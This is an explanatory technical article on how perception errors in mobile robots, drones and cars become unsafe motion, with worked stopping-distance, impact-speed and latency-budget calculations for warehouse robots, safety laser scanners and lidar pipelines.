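# How Perception Errors Become Unsafe Motion in Mobile Robots: Stopping Distance, Latency and Safe-Stop Design

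## From sensor reading to motion command

A mobile robot moves under its own control through a space it shares with other things and often with people. Examples include warehouse vehicles that carry shelves, delivery robots on pavements and driverless cars. Each has sensors, usually cameras or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and software that turns the readings into commands for motors, steering and brakes. Perception is the part of that software that works out what is nearby and where it is.

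Even the best perception systems make errors, but an error can hurt someone only through the robot's motion. The robot may keep going when it should brake, or brake or swerve when it should keep going. Whether an injury results depends on how fast the robot was moving, how long it took to react and how hard it could brake. The error becomes motion through a chain of stages between the sensor and the brakes.

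### The chain of stages

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes a modular layout that driverless cars, ground robots and drones largely share. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, the documented design of an open-source driving system, is a convenient example of this layout.

In the first stage, sensing, drivers for the cameras, lidar and radar collect the raw data, clean it up and pass on images and point clouds, which are sets of measured points in space. Detection then processes these one frame at a time and passes on a list of objects, each with a class (person, car, cart), a position and a size. A missed detection is a real object that does not appear on the list, while a false detection is a listed object that is not there or not in the robot's way.

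Tracking matches the objects in each of these lists to those from earlier frames, gives each object an identity and estimates its speed and direction. The result for each object is a track, a running estimate of its position and velocity. Prediction extends each track into the path the object will probably follow over the next few seconds.

The planner computes a path and a speed from the predicted objects, the map, the robot's estimated position and its destination. The controller converts these into throttle, brake and steering commands. In Apollo, another open driving system, a separate interface then sends those commands to the vehicle's hardware, and the brakes begin to slow the wheels.

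Real systems depart from this outline. Autoware's reference implementation sends the planner raw obstacle points alongside the list of detected objects, so the planner can still treat an unrecognised object as an obstacle. Many warehouse robots use fewer steps. Nav2, a navigation framework for mobile robots, builds a model of the surroundings from sensor data, plans a path through it and computes velocities for the motors. That model may represent a person only as occupied floor, with no object class or track.

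Sensor readings can also stop the robot without going through the planner. Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* reads the sensors directly and stops or slows the robot when a collision looks imminent within a set area around it. Its developers compare it to a certified safety scanner, but note that it runs on an ordinary processor with any kind of sensor and has no hard real-time safety certification. The stop that a certified scanner triggers is a safety function, meaning that its failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, so engineers build it and assess it to a stated reliability. Camera software that recognises people usually isn't built and assessed this way.

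Newer designs merge some of the stages. The roadmap in Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* starts with a learned planner that uses conventional perception and ends with a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into a driving path. Autoware 2.0.0 still uses the rule-based chain by default. A single network can presumably make the same errors, but it produces no object list in which an engineer could find them. Autoware's developers name this as one of the main open problems with such networks, because it makes them hard to debug and validate.

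### A person steps out from behind a rack

A robot might be travelling down a warehouse aisle at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, as a worker is about to step out from behind a rack. Haug, Stippel and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar encounter in *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (AMRs are autonomous mobile robots). Their software uses a single camera to find a person in the image, fit a skeleton of body points and compute the person's position, 20 times a second. It also estimates from the direction of the head whether the worker has noticed the robot. At one moment in the 25-second encounter, the worker was about 2.1 metres ahead and looking elsewhere.

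While the rack hides the worker, there is nothing to detect and no error. Once an arm and a foot come into view, the detector may still need more of the body, so a frame or two can pass without the worker on the object list.

The tracker usually has to confirm a detection before it starts a track. In *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019), a new object gets a track only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames. This rule keeps brief false detections from becoming tracks, and recent systems such as the one in *Optimizing Cooperative Multi-Object Tracking using Graph Signal Processing* (2025) still use a version of it. If the rule requires three frames, confirmation takes about 0.15 seconds at 20 frames a second, and the robot travels a little over 20 centimetres in that time.

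The new track also starts with a velocity of zero, as in *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026). The planner therefore treats the person as standing still at the edge of the aisle at first, and a path that squeezes past may satisfy its rules. Over the next few frames, the velocity estimate approaches the person's actual velocity, and the person's predicted path crosses the robot's. The planner then commands a stop, and the robot brakes. Not every system starts from zero. CenterPoint, a lidar detector evaluated in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026), estimates velocity along with position.

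Even when nothing goes wrong, the robot uses up some of its available distance before it starts braking, which leaves less to absorb any error.

### Which errors lead to which commands

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) sorts perception errors into missed objects, false objects, wrong classes and wrong measurements. These categories describe errors in a single frame. Timing also matters on a moving robot, so the table below adds late and intermittent detection.

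| Error | What the planner works from | Command it tends to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | An empty aisle | No braking |
| Late detection | A person who appears when already close | Late, hard braking |
| Intermittent detection | A person who comes and goes | Brakes that go on and off; a stopped robot may drive off again |
| False detection | An obstacle in an empty aisle | Needless braking, or a swerve around nothing |
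| Wrong distance | A person farther away or nearer than in reality | Late braking if too far, needless braking if too near |
| Wrong sideways position | A person beside the path instead of in it, or the reverse | No braking, or a swerve towards the person |
| Wrong velocity | A person who will clear the path, or enter it, at the wrong moment | Late or needless braking |
| Wrong class | A person labelled as a fixed object | Late braking, because the prediction has the "object" staying put |

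Simulation supports several of these pairings. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) fed errors into two standard car controllers, one for emergency braking and one for keeping distance. An object that vanished briefly delayed braking, a phantom object triggered unnecessary braking, and a flickering object made the brakes oscillate. The rows on sideways position and class rest more on reasoning about what the planner does with its input.

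A distance or velocity error of a given size can be dangerous or merely annoying, depending on its direction. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) likens errors where an object is closer or slower than the software reports to missed detections, because the software may treat an unsafe situation as safe. It likens the opposite errors to false detections. This grouping works for distance in any setting, but for velocity it fits a car following another car. A person crossing an aisle can reverse it, because a worker who walks faster than the track indicates may reach the robot's path sooner than the planner allowed for.

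Haug and colleagues' software can misjudge distance without malfunctioning. A single camera does not measure depth, so the software scales each skeleton to average human proportions, with a shoulder span of about 45 centimetres. It therefore tends to place smaller-than-average workers too far away, which is the dangerous error, and larger ones too near.

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) notes that a large enough position error can count as both a missed detection at the true position and a false detection at the reported one. For roads, it treats an error of about one metre as enough to put a vehicle in the wrong lane. A smaller error would be enough to cause the same problem in a narrow aisle.

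Misclassifications and identity switches cause harm mainly by leading the robot to predict the wrong path for a person or object. In an identity switch, the tracker swaps the tracks of two people as they pass each other, so each is assigned the other's direction. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists both among the upstream errors that degrade predicted paths.

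A robot that has correctly stopped for a worker may drive off again if the worker bends down to pick up a box and the detector loses them because of the unusual posture. This failure is easy to overlook because the robot's first response was right. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) tested a simple stop-or-proceed rule for robots near people. When their software had no position estimate for a person, the output was to proceed, the same output such a rule gives for an empty floor.

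### What later stages absorb and what they amplify

If the worker is in plain view with an established track and the detector misses two frames, the tracker extends the track at its last estimated velocity. The next detection matches the extended track, so the planner's input has no gap. Taiwo and Ekechi's tracker continues a track through up to two missed detections this way.

A tracker can coast through only a limited number of missed detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a car approaches another that has stopped in its lane. Eight consecutive missed detections have almost no effect, but the tracker loses the stopped car after the ninth. A calculation from the physics of the approach shows that five more misses, fourteen in total, lead to a crash.

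If the two missed frames come when the worker first appears from behind the rack, the tracker has no track to carry forward. Under a rule that requires consecutive detections, each missed frame resets the count. A detector that found the worker in two of every three frames, in a regular pattern, would never satisfy a rule of three in a row, so the planner would receive no report of the worker. Designers can reduce this problem. For example, the tracker in *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* keeps doubtful tracks in a pool as tentative ones and can revive them when the object reappears.

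Predicting a person's motion amplifies errors in their measured position. Taiwo and Ekechi measured this on video of pedestrians in two outdoor scenes, using predictions that assumed constant velocity. The predictions were off by a little over 0.6 metres in both scenes at 0.4 seconds ahead, and by 1.46 and 2.06 metres at two seconds. When they made the same predictions from positions marked by hand, the two-second errors fell to 0.39 and 0.50 metres. The pedestrians were therefore fairly predictable, and most of the error came from the camera-based measurements. With an error of 1.5 metres, a robot could easily place a person behind a rack when they are in the middle of an aisle.

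The tracker's memory that protects a real person also prolongs a false detection. One of Zhang and colleagues' rules for how errors spread is that tracking can turn an error in some frames into an error in all of them. Kaul and colleagues found an example in recorded driving data, where a phantom object stayed in the tracker's output for 19 seconds, about 20 metres ahead of the car. The required braking was mild at any one moment, but by their measure it added up to a loss of speed of about 7 metres per second, or 26 kilometres per hour.

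### When an error changes the outcome

Most perception errors make little difference to the motion. Kaul and colleagues point out that standard accuracy scores don't show this, because missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing one 10 metres straight ahead. They scored each missed object by the hardest braking it would have required, and each false detection by how much speed the vehicle would have lost. Between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below their chosen thresholds for concern, depending on the detector, the dataset and the type of error.

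That range is rough because the thresholds are a matter of judgement and the method does not include a planner. Its filter for possible collisions was also deliberately generous. In one dataset, about 90 percent of the missed cars it rated critical were not in the vehicle's path, so the share of harmless errors may well be higher.

How much a perception error matters depends on how much room the robot in the aisle has left to stop. If the detector misses the worker at 15 metres and finds them at 12, the robot brakes slightly later and still stops with space to spare. If it misses the worker at two metres, there may be no command that prevents contact. An error matters if it changes the command while the robot still has room to stop and nothing corrects it before that room runs out. After that, even a perfect detection cannot prevent the collision, though braking will still reduce the impact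 speed. The room needed to stop depends mainly on speed, delay and braking, which the next section quantifies.

Recorded data cannot fully separate harmful errors from harmless ones, because a robot's response changes what its sensors pick up next. A robot that slows when it first detects a worker's sleeve captures more frames per metre travelled, so it has more chances to confirm the worker. A robot that steers around a false detection may move to a position where a rack blocks its camera's view of a real person. Engineers call a test closed loop if it includes this feedback. Kaul and colleagues scored logged drives, and Taiwo and Ekechi placed imaginary, stationary robots into existing video, so neither study was closed loop. Ganiuly and colleagues' experiments were closed loop, because their simulated cars braked and took the next lidar scan from their new positions.

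## Stopping distance and impact speed

A robot that has to stop covers ground in two phases. During the response time T, from the moment an object becomes detectable until the brakes take hold, the robot keeps moving at its original speed v and covers a distance of vT. It then slows at a deceleration b until it stands still. Braking takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the braking distance is v²/(2b). The stopping distance is the sum of the two:

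stopping distance = vT + v²/(2b)

Suppose the warehouse robot from the previous section travels at 1.5 m/s, with a response time of 0.4 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s². It travels 0.60 metres before it starts braking and 0.75 metres while braking, so it needs 1.35 metres to stop. If the response time doubles to 0.8 seconds, it needs 1.95 metres.

The formula treats the brakes as either off or fully on. Real brakes take a short time to build up force, and T can include that time. SICK's *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022), the manual for an outdoor safety laser scanner, uses the same sum but splits the delay into the scanner's share and the vehicle controller's share.

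Doubling the speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second. At 3 m/s the same robot would need 4.2 metres to stop, a little over three times as much as at 1.5 m/s. Delivery robots travel at about these speeds. *CostNav* (2025), a navigation benchmark, bases its robot speeds on the specifications of two robots, one with a top speed of 6 km/h and the other with a nominal speed of 12.8 km/h. With the example's delay and brakes, the slower one would need 1.6 metres to stop and the faster one 5.6.

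The square law is not exact for every machine. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) bounds the braking distances of two test robots with a straight line. Such a line can be a safe approximation over the tested speeds, but it becomes unsafe at higher speeds if the true relationship is a curve.

### A person walking towards the robot

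A person who walks towards the robot at speed u keeps walking until the robot has stopped, which takes T + v/b seconds. The clear distance the robot needs is then:

vT + v²/(2b) + u(T + v/b)

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum for fixed robot arms and adds an allowance for measurement error and for how far someone can reach in before the scanner detects them. It sets u to 1.6 m/s, the walking speed in the safety standard ISO 13855. The same sum works for a mobile robot because it describes only how fast the gap closes.

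The example robot takes 1.4 seconds to stop. In that time the person walks 2.24 metres, more than the robot travels, and together they cover about 3.6 metres. With a response time of 0.8 seconds, the combined distance is about 4.8 metres. Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds 31 centimetres, because both are still moving. If the person were running at 3 m/s, the original 3.6 metres would rise to about 5.6 metres.

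The sum is pessimistic for most people who see a robot coming, because they would slow down or step aside. It is less so for someone looking elsewhere, like the worker in Haug and colleagues' simulation.

### The highest safe speed

Often the detection range is fixed, by the sensor or by a rack that blocks the view, and the speed is what the designer can choose. Setting the stopping distance equal to the detection range d and solving for v gives the highest speed from which the robot can stop for a standing person:

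v = b(√(T² + 2d/b) − T)

For a person walking towards the robot, the equivalent is:

v = √(u² + b²T² + 2bd) − u − bT

The worker described by Haug and colleagues was about 2.1 metres ahead. At that range, the example robot could safely travel at up to 2.0 m/s if the worker stood still, but only 0.84 m/s if the worker walked straight at it. Its actual speed of 1.5 m/s is safe in the first case and much too fast in the second.

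If the delay is very short, the first formula reduces to √(2bd), so doubling the safe speed requires four times the range. As the delay becomes very long, the formula approaches d/T, and better brakes make almost no difference. The robot travels farther during the delay than while braking whenever its speed is below 2bT. This threshold is 1.2 m/s for the example robot, so the two distances are fairly similar at 1.5 m/s. Doubling the response time raises the threshold to 2.4 m/s, making the delay distance the larger of the two.

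When a person is walking, the robot's deceleration matters more relative to its response time, because the person also covers ground while the robot slows down. In the example, halving the response time would shorten the 3.6 metres by about 0.6, and doubling the deceleration would shorten it by about 1.2.

In *Roofline Model for UAVs*, Krishnan, Wan and colleagues (2022) apply the formula for a stationary obstacle to drones. Their example drone can decelerate at 50 m/s² and see 10 metres ahead. Its safe speed is about 9 m/s with one decision per second and 31 m/s with 100, but no decision rate can raise it above 32 m/s. They call the point where safe speed levels off the knee point. Beyond it, only a longer sensing range or stronger deceleration raises the safe speed much.

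Their T is the time between decisions, but a stopping calculation needs the whole delay from camera to motor, which can be much longer. A computer that works on several frames at once may issue 100 commands a second even though each frame takes much longer than a hundredth of a second to result in a command at the motor.

Krishnan and colleagues also flew four drones towards an obstacle three metres away, five times at each speed. The formula predicted a safe speed of 2.13 m/s for the lightest drone. In flight, the fastest speed at which it never overshot was 1.9 m/s, and at 2.0 m/s it overshot twice in five attempts. The predictions for the four drones were between 5 and 10 percent too high. Krishnan and colleagues consider this harmless for choosing an onboard computer, since the computer will then be fast enough, but overestimating the safe speed is unsafe when setting a speed limit.

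A robot running at its highest safe speed may be less productive than a slower one. The faster robot needs a larger clear area, and people who are not working with it enter a larger area more often, which stops the robot. For this reason, Bajrami and colleagues proposed cutting the safety distance in one production cell from 1.74 to 1.44 metres. They measured an average productivity gain of 9 percent across the two cells in their trial.

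### When the robot notices the person too late

Now suppose that the robot notices a standing person only 1.0 metre ahead. It travels 0.6 metres before the brakes take hold, which leaves 0.4 metres for braking. Constant braking lowers the square of the speed by 2b for every metre travelled, so the speed at contact is:

impact speed = √(v² − 2b(d − vT))

For the example, this is √(2.25 − 1.2), or about 1.0 m/s. The robot has about three quarters of the distance it needs to stop, but it still hits the person at two thirds of its original speed. With a response time of 0.8 seconds, it hits them at the full 1.5 m/s, before it starts to brake. The robot hits at full speed whenever d is less than vT.

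The impact speed is so high because a braking robot loses most of its speed near the end of the stop. If the robot has started to slow down before contact, the formula simplifies to √(2bs), where s is how many metres short of the full stopping distance it was, so even a small shortfall produces a high impact speed. If the designers of the example robot left it exactly enough room to stop but forgot the 0.15 seconds its tracker takes to confirm a person, it hits the person at about 0.8 m/s.

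Slowing down slightly beforehand has an equally large effect in the other direction. If the example robot were travelling at 1.23 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s, it would stop just short of the person 1.0 metre away.

If that person is walking towards the robot, the gap closes at 3.1 m/s and they collide after about a third of a second, before the brakes start to slow the robot. The injury depends on this closing speed, the robot's mass and shape, and where it hits the body.

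### A car at urban speed

A car at 50 km/h travels at 13.9 m/s. Hard braking on a dry road might slow it at 7 m/s². With the same response time of 0.4 seconds, the car covers 5.6 metres before braking starts and 13.8 metres while braking, or 19.3 metres in all. Doubling the response time adds another 5.6 metres. If rain cuts the deceleration to 4 m/s², the stopping distance with the 0.4-second response time rises to about 30 metres.

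Pedestrians usually walk across a car's path rather than towards it. The car needs 2.4 seconds to stop on the dry road, and a pedestrian can walk 3.8 metres in that time. Someone still on the pavement when the car comes within its stopping distance can therefore be in front of it before it stops.

If the car detects a standing pedestrian 15 metres ahead, it hits them at 7.8 m/s (28 km/h). Doubling the response time raises the impact speed to 42 km/h. With the original response time, a car travelling at 43 km/h would have stopped just in time.

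Short delays also have larger effects at this speed. If a car has exactly enough room to stop but loses one frame at 20 frames a second, it travels an extra 0.7 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h.

### What changes the deceleration

The deceleration b is often the least certain number in these calculations, because it depends on the load and the floor as well as the brakes. *Test braking distance*, guidance from the warehouse robot maker MiR, lists payload, payload position, floor friction and slope among the factors that lengthen braking.

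If the brakes limit the stopping force, a load that doubles the robot's total mass halves its deceleration. If grip is the limit instead, mass has little effect on deceleration, because a heavier robot also presses harder on the floor. MiR also warns that braking distance grows as the payload's centre of gravity moves further behind the drive wheels, presumably because those wheels then carry less of the weight.

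On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes, and a 5 percent slope reduces deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². *More Than Just Braking* (2026), by the brake manufacturer mayr, points out that a vehicle may also speed up on a slope before its brakes engage. If the example robot rolls freely for 0.2 seconds on that slope, it gains about 0.1 m/s, which adds roughly another 16 centimetres to the stopping distance.

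Grip limits deceleration to the friction coefficient times gravitational acceleration, so a floor with a coefficient of 0.1 allows only about 1.0 m/s², however good the brakes are. SICK's manual (copy on ManualsHive) requires using the braking distance for unfavourable conditions wherever water, snow or ice might make the ground slippery. It also adds a supplement for the gradual loss of braking force.

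The table applies illustrative values of these effects to the example robot at 1.5 m/s. All rows except the second use a response time of 0.4 seconds.

| Condition | Deceleration (m/s²) | Distance needed, person standing (m) | Distance needed, person approaching at 1.6 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.5 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
| Response time doubled | 1.5 | 1.95 | 4.8 |
| Brakes worn, 20 percent less force | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
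| 5 percent downhill slope, or friction coefficient of 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Total mass doubled by the load | 0.75 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Total mass doubled, on the slope | 0.25 | 5.1 | 15.3 |

The last row is much worse than the separate effects of load and slope would suggest. The load halves the deceleration to 0.75 m/s², and the slope then removes two thirds of what is left. A robot that passes brake tests fully loaded on a level floor and empty on the slope could still fail badly when fully loaded on the slope.

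A tall robot that brakes too hard tips forward, so stronger brakes do not always help. On a level floor, the robot tips when its deceleration exceeds gx/h, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, h is the height of the centre of gravity and x is its horizontal distance behind the front wheels. If the centre of gravity is 0.9 metres up and 0.15 metres behind the front wheels, the limit is 1.6 m/s², barely above the example's deceleration. On the 5 percent slope, the limit falls to about 1.1 m/s², so braking at 1.5 m/s² would tip the robot over. A load that might slide or break can require an even lower limit.

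Designers therefore use a worst-case deceleration rather than an average one. If they allow 1.35 metres for stopping and worn brakes slow the robot at 1.2 m/s² instead of 1.5 m/s², it hits a standing person at about 0.7 m/s. The same reasoning applies to the delay. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* interprets the safety standard ISO 13849-1 as requiring the worst-case response time of every component that contributes to the safety function.

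The worst case has to be measured. *A3P5 NEMESIS Integrated Rover Design for Environmental Reconnaissance and Robotic Sampling* (2026) recommends measuring a small rover's deceleration on the relevant surfaces and slopes instead of taking it from the specification of an unloaded motor. MiR requires brake tests with the maximum payload and on the steepest supported decline in the robot's work area, with five runs at each speed. It also requires a test with the lightest production payload, so testing only the heaviest load is evidently not always enough.

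A single worst-case value makes the robot slower than necessary most of the time. The European Patent Office's *AGV Having Dynamic Safety Zone* (2022) describes an alternative in which an automated guided vehicle lowers its speed or enlarges its safety zone when it detects that its payload differs significantly from the preset mass. The vehicle can go somewhat faster when the load is light, but safety depends on it detecting the load correctly.

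### Swerving instead of braking

A robot that swerves only has to move far enough sideways to clear the obstacle before reaching it. *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza, 2019) calculates how fast such a robot can go, assuming that obstacles stand still, the robot keeps its forward speed and its acceleration has a fixed maximum.

Let R be the distance at which the robot detects the obstacle, and r the sideways distance it has to move, which is the radius of the robot plus that of the obstacle. The robot accelerates sideways at a for the first half of this distance and brakes sideways for the second half. Each half takes √(r/a) seconds. The robot reaches the obstacle after R/v seconds, so its highest speed is:

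v = R/(T + 2√(r/a))

Here T is the delay before the robot starts to swerve. The time needed to move sideways does not depend on the forward speed, so the safe speed is proportional to the detection range. For a braking robot, the safe speed grows only as the square root of the range when the delay is small.

As a result, swerving helps mainly at high speed. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, calculate the maximum speed at which a drone can swerve around obstacles, given a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², a delay of 15 milliseconds and an r of 0.8 metres. The limit is 3.4 m/s if the drone detects obstacles at two metres and 13.8 m/s at eight. If it braked at 10 m/s² instead, the stopping formula would allow about 6.2 and 12.5 m/s, ignoring the drone's own size. Braking therefore allows a higher speed at two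 metres, while swerving allows a slightly higher speed at eight. The warehouse robot would need about 2.8 metres to move 0.8 metres sideways at 1.5 m/s², more than twice its stopping distance, even if its wheels allowed it to move that way.

Small differences in sensor delay have little effect on the speed limit at these accelerations. With a range of two metres, replacing an ordinary camera (26 milliseconds) with an event camera (7 milliseconds), which reports changes in brightness as they happen, raises the limit from 3.38 to 3.49 m/s. The gain is larger for more agile drones. DroneBelow, a drone news site, reported an increase of about 12 percent for a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 20, but noted that the most powerful drones had a ratio closer to 10.

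Real drones also have to tilt before they can accelerate sideways. Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021), in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, added this rotation time to the limit and tested three navigation systems in simulation, with a pole six metres ahead. With perfect depth measurements, all three systems avoided the pole every time at speeds up to 5 m/s. With realistic, noisy measurements, the system that built a map failed completely at 5 m/s and above. It needed two or three observations before it added the pole to its map, so its effective delay was much longer than its 65-millisecond computing time.

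Mandaokar and Rinner extend the limit to obstacles that are themselves moving. They also correct a weakness in the original version, in which the drone may finish its sidestep only as it draws level with the obstacle and could clip it before then. They require the drone to have moved aside by the time the gap has shrunk to r. For an obstacle flying straight at the drone at speed w, the limit becomes:

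v = (R − r)/(T + √(2r/a)) − w

The sidestep time is shorter here because the drone does not have to stop moving sideways by that moment. Each metre per second of obstacle speed reduces the drone's own allowable speed by the same amount. Their drone had an acceleration limit of 15 m/s² and a median delay of 75 milliseconds in indoor flights. If it detected a ball five metres away, it could handle a closing speed of about 10.5 m/s. With the ball thrown at 6.4 m/s, their indoor average, the drone itself could fly at about 4 m/s. An extra metre of detection range would raise the closing speed limit by 2.5 m/s, while cutting the delay by 10 milliseconds would raise it by less than 0.3 m/s. Mandaokar and Rinner likewise conclude that range matters more than latency for fast avoidance.

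Their drone dodged the ball in all 59 flight tests, 20 indoors on a safety tether and 39 outdoors. These results do not show the exact limit, because the drone avoided the ball even when it started its dodge too late to meet the condition, which happened in 5 of the indoor tests and 7 of the 15 outdoor tests in forward flight. The condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, since it assumes a head-on approach and leaves out the drone's braking during the dodge. The tests also provide little evidence about avoiding people, because the software deliberately filtered out anything moving at less than 1 m/s over the ground.

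## Where the response time goes

The examples so far used a single response time, usually 0.4 seconds. In a real robot, the response time is the sum of many smaller delays, and the robot spends much of it waiting rather than computing.

A designer can start from the longest response time the robot can afford, which is its latency budget, and divide it among the stages. Solving the stopping formula for T gives that limit. For a person walking towards the robot at speed u, it is:

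T = (d − v²/(2b) − uv/b)/(v + u)

If the example robot travels at 1.5 m/s and can detect an approaching person 4 metres away, it has 0.53 seconds to start braking. At 5 metres it has 0.85 seconds. At 2.35 metres it has no time to spare, because the robot and the person together cover that distance while the robot brakes.

### A laser scanner wired to the brakes

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam around a horizontal plane near the floor. If the scanner detects anything inside the protective field, an area set in advance around the robot, it switches off an output and the brakes engage, with no step that has to recognise a person.

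SICK's *microScan3 Pro I/O, microScan3 Pro I/O − EFI‑pro Safety laser scanners* (2023) gives the scanner's response time as the scan cycle multiplied by the number of scans that must agree, plus a fixed time for processing and output. The response time is 90 milliseconds with a 40-millisecond cycle, the preset of two scans and the fastest output. A setting that protects against interference from other scanners can add one to three milliseconds per scan.

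The 90 milliseconds is a maximum. If a leg enters the field just after the beam has passed, almost a full cycle goes by before the first hit, and the second hit follows one cycle later. If the leg enters just before the beam arrives, the scanner responds in about 50 milliseconds.

SICK refers readers to the vehicle's documentation for the controller and brake delays, so the table uses assumed values for them. The worst-alignment column covers the case where the person appears at the least favourable moment.

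| Stage | Average (ms) | Worst alignment (ms) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the beam to reach the person | 20 | 40 | Specified |
| Second scan | 40 | 40 | Specified |
| Processing and output | 10 | 10 | Specified |
| Safety controller and signals | 20 | 20 | Assumed |
| Brakes taking hold | 100 | 100 | Assumed |
| Total | 190 | 210 | |

At 1.5 m/s the robot travels 32 centimetres in 210 milliseconds. With these values, more than half of the delay comes after the scanner has responded, so a faster scanner would help less than faster brakes.

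Response time also increases when one of a robot's two scanners switches the brakes through the other over a network. SICK puts the increase at 63 milliseconds plus the transmission time. A designer who used the data sheet's response time for a single scanner would set the field about 10 centimetres too short.

A slower scan can still be the better choice. The longest-range version of this scanner can detect a leg at up to 7 metres with a 40-millisecond cycle and at up to 9 metres with a 50-millisecond cycle. Two scans take 20 milliseconds longer at the slower setting, and if a person is approaching, the gap closes by another 6 centimetres in that time, but the detection range increases by two metres.

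### Why several scans have to agree

A single detection may come from an insect, a weld spark or a speck of dust. SICK's glossary entry *Multiple sampling* explains that requiring detections in more scans prevents some of these unnecessary stops but lengthens the response time. The Robot Report, a trade publication, says this setting is often misunderstood and notes that the detections must be consecutive. The default is usually two.

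With a 40-millisecond cycle, the example robot travels another 6 centimetres during each additional scan. If a person is walking towards it, the gap between them shrinks by 12 centimetres. SICK allows up to 16 scans, which would take 650 milliseconds, and the robot would travel almost a metre in that time. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ series* lists a similar range, from 60 milliseconds for two scans to 480 for 16.

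Outdoor robots need more scans because of the weather. SICK's outdoor scanner manual, copied on ManualsHive, recommends at least four if the response time permits. In a simulation based on real measurements, SICK calculated that four scans with a four-metre field give 99 percent availability in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour or fog with 50 metres of visibility. Going from two scans to four adds 80 milliseconds to the response time at a 40-millisecond cycle.

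Requiring too many scans can also cause a missed detection. When a fixed scanner guards a doorway with a vertical field, SICK tells users to keep to two scans, because a person might otherwise walk through the thin field before the scanner has detected them in enough scans. A robot's horizontal field is much deeper, so extra scans mainly add response time.

### A lidar pipeline with a neural network

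*ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) timed the detection stages of Apollo and Autoware on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. Apollo processed recorded drives, and Autoware ran in a simulator. Apollo took an average of 8 milliseconds to detect objects in camera images and 116 milliseconds in lidar data, then 4 milliseconds to combine the results. Autoware's lidar detection took 128 milliseconds. The fast camera detector barely shortens Apollo's response time because the fusion stage waits for the lidar results.

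The next table gives a budget based on Apollo's measured times and its default lidar rate of ten sweeps a second. Its assumptions are that each sweep starts and ends behind the robot, that the tracker needs three detections in a row, and that the planner runs ten times a second. The controller and brakes take as long as they do in the scanner's budget.

| Stage | Average (ms) | Worst alignment (ms) | Basis |
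|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the beam to reach the person | 50 | 100 | Lidar rate |
| Completing the sweep | 50 | 50 | Lidar rate |
| Waiting for the detector to finish earlier data | 58 | 116 | Calculated |
| Lidar detection | 116 | 116 | Measured |
| Fusion with camera results | 4 | 4 | Measured |
| Two more detections to confirm the track | 232 | 232 | Calculated |
| Waiting for the planner's next cycle | 50 | 100 | Assumed |
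| Planning | 50 | 50 | Assumed |
| Controller and signals | 20 | 20 | Assumed |
| Brakes taking hold | 100 | 100 | Assumed |
| Total | 730 | 888 | |

The total is about four times the scanner's. A car at 50 km/h would travel 10 to 12 metres before its brakes engaged. A warehouse robot with similar software would travel 1.1 to 1.3 metres at 1.5 m/s. If it detected an approaching person at 5 metres, the average delay would fit within its budget of 0.85 seconds, but the delay at the worst alignment would exceed it.

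The neural network accounts for only 116 milliseconds, but its speed also determines two other rows. A new sweep may arrive just after the detector has started on an old one and have to wait for it to finish. The tracker's confirmation takes two further detector cycles. Halving the detection time would save about 230 milliseconds with the worst-case timing if the lidar's rate also doubled. At ten sweeps a second, the detector would have to wait for new data and the saving would be smaller.

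A smaller neural network can reduce computing to a very small part of the response time. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a small camera-guided vehicle with a wireless link between its parts. The median delay from image capture to motor signal was 59.5 milliseconds. The neural network took 2.5 milliseconds, and most of the rest was spent transporting data.

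Even that measurement leaves out part of the delay, because the clock started when the camera node stamped the image, after the sensor had exposed it and read it out. A separate test found that those two steps took at most about 37 milliseconds. The vehicle's sessions contain 5,760 frames in 727 seconds, or about eight a second. If the vehicle used every recorded frame, an object that appeared just after one frame waited up to 126 milliseconds for the next, twice the median delay that followed.

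### Waiting between stages

A stage that runs every 100 milliseconds on its own clock leaves new data waiting for 50 milliseconds on average and 100 at most. Three such stages in a row can add as much as 300 milliseconds of waiting. A stage that starts when data arrive avoids this wait if the processor is free.

Many robots run on ROS 2, a framework that passes messages between programs. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes an experiment that split Autoware's delay into computing, communication and time spent waiting for timers. Giving incoming messages priority over timers increased the total delay because later steps waited longer for the timers. Varying the processor's speed to save power also delayed the timers.

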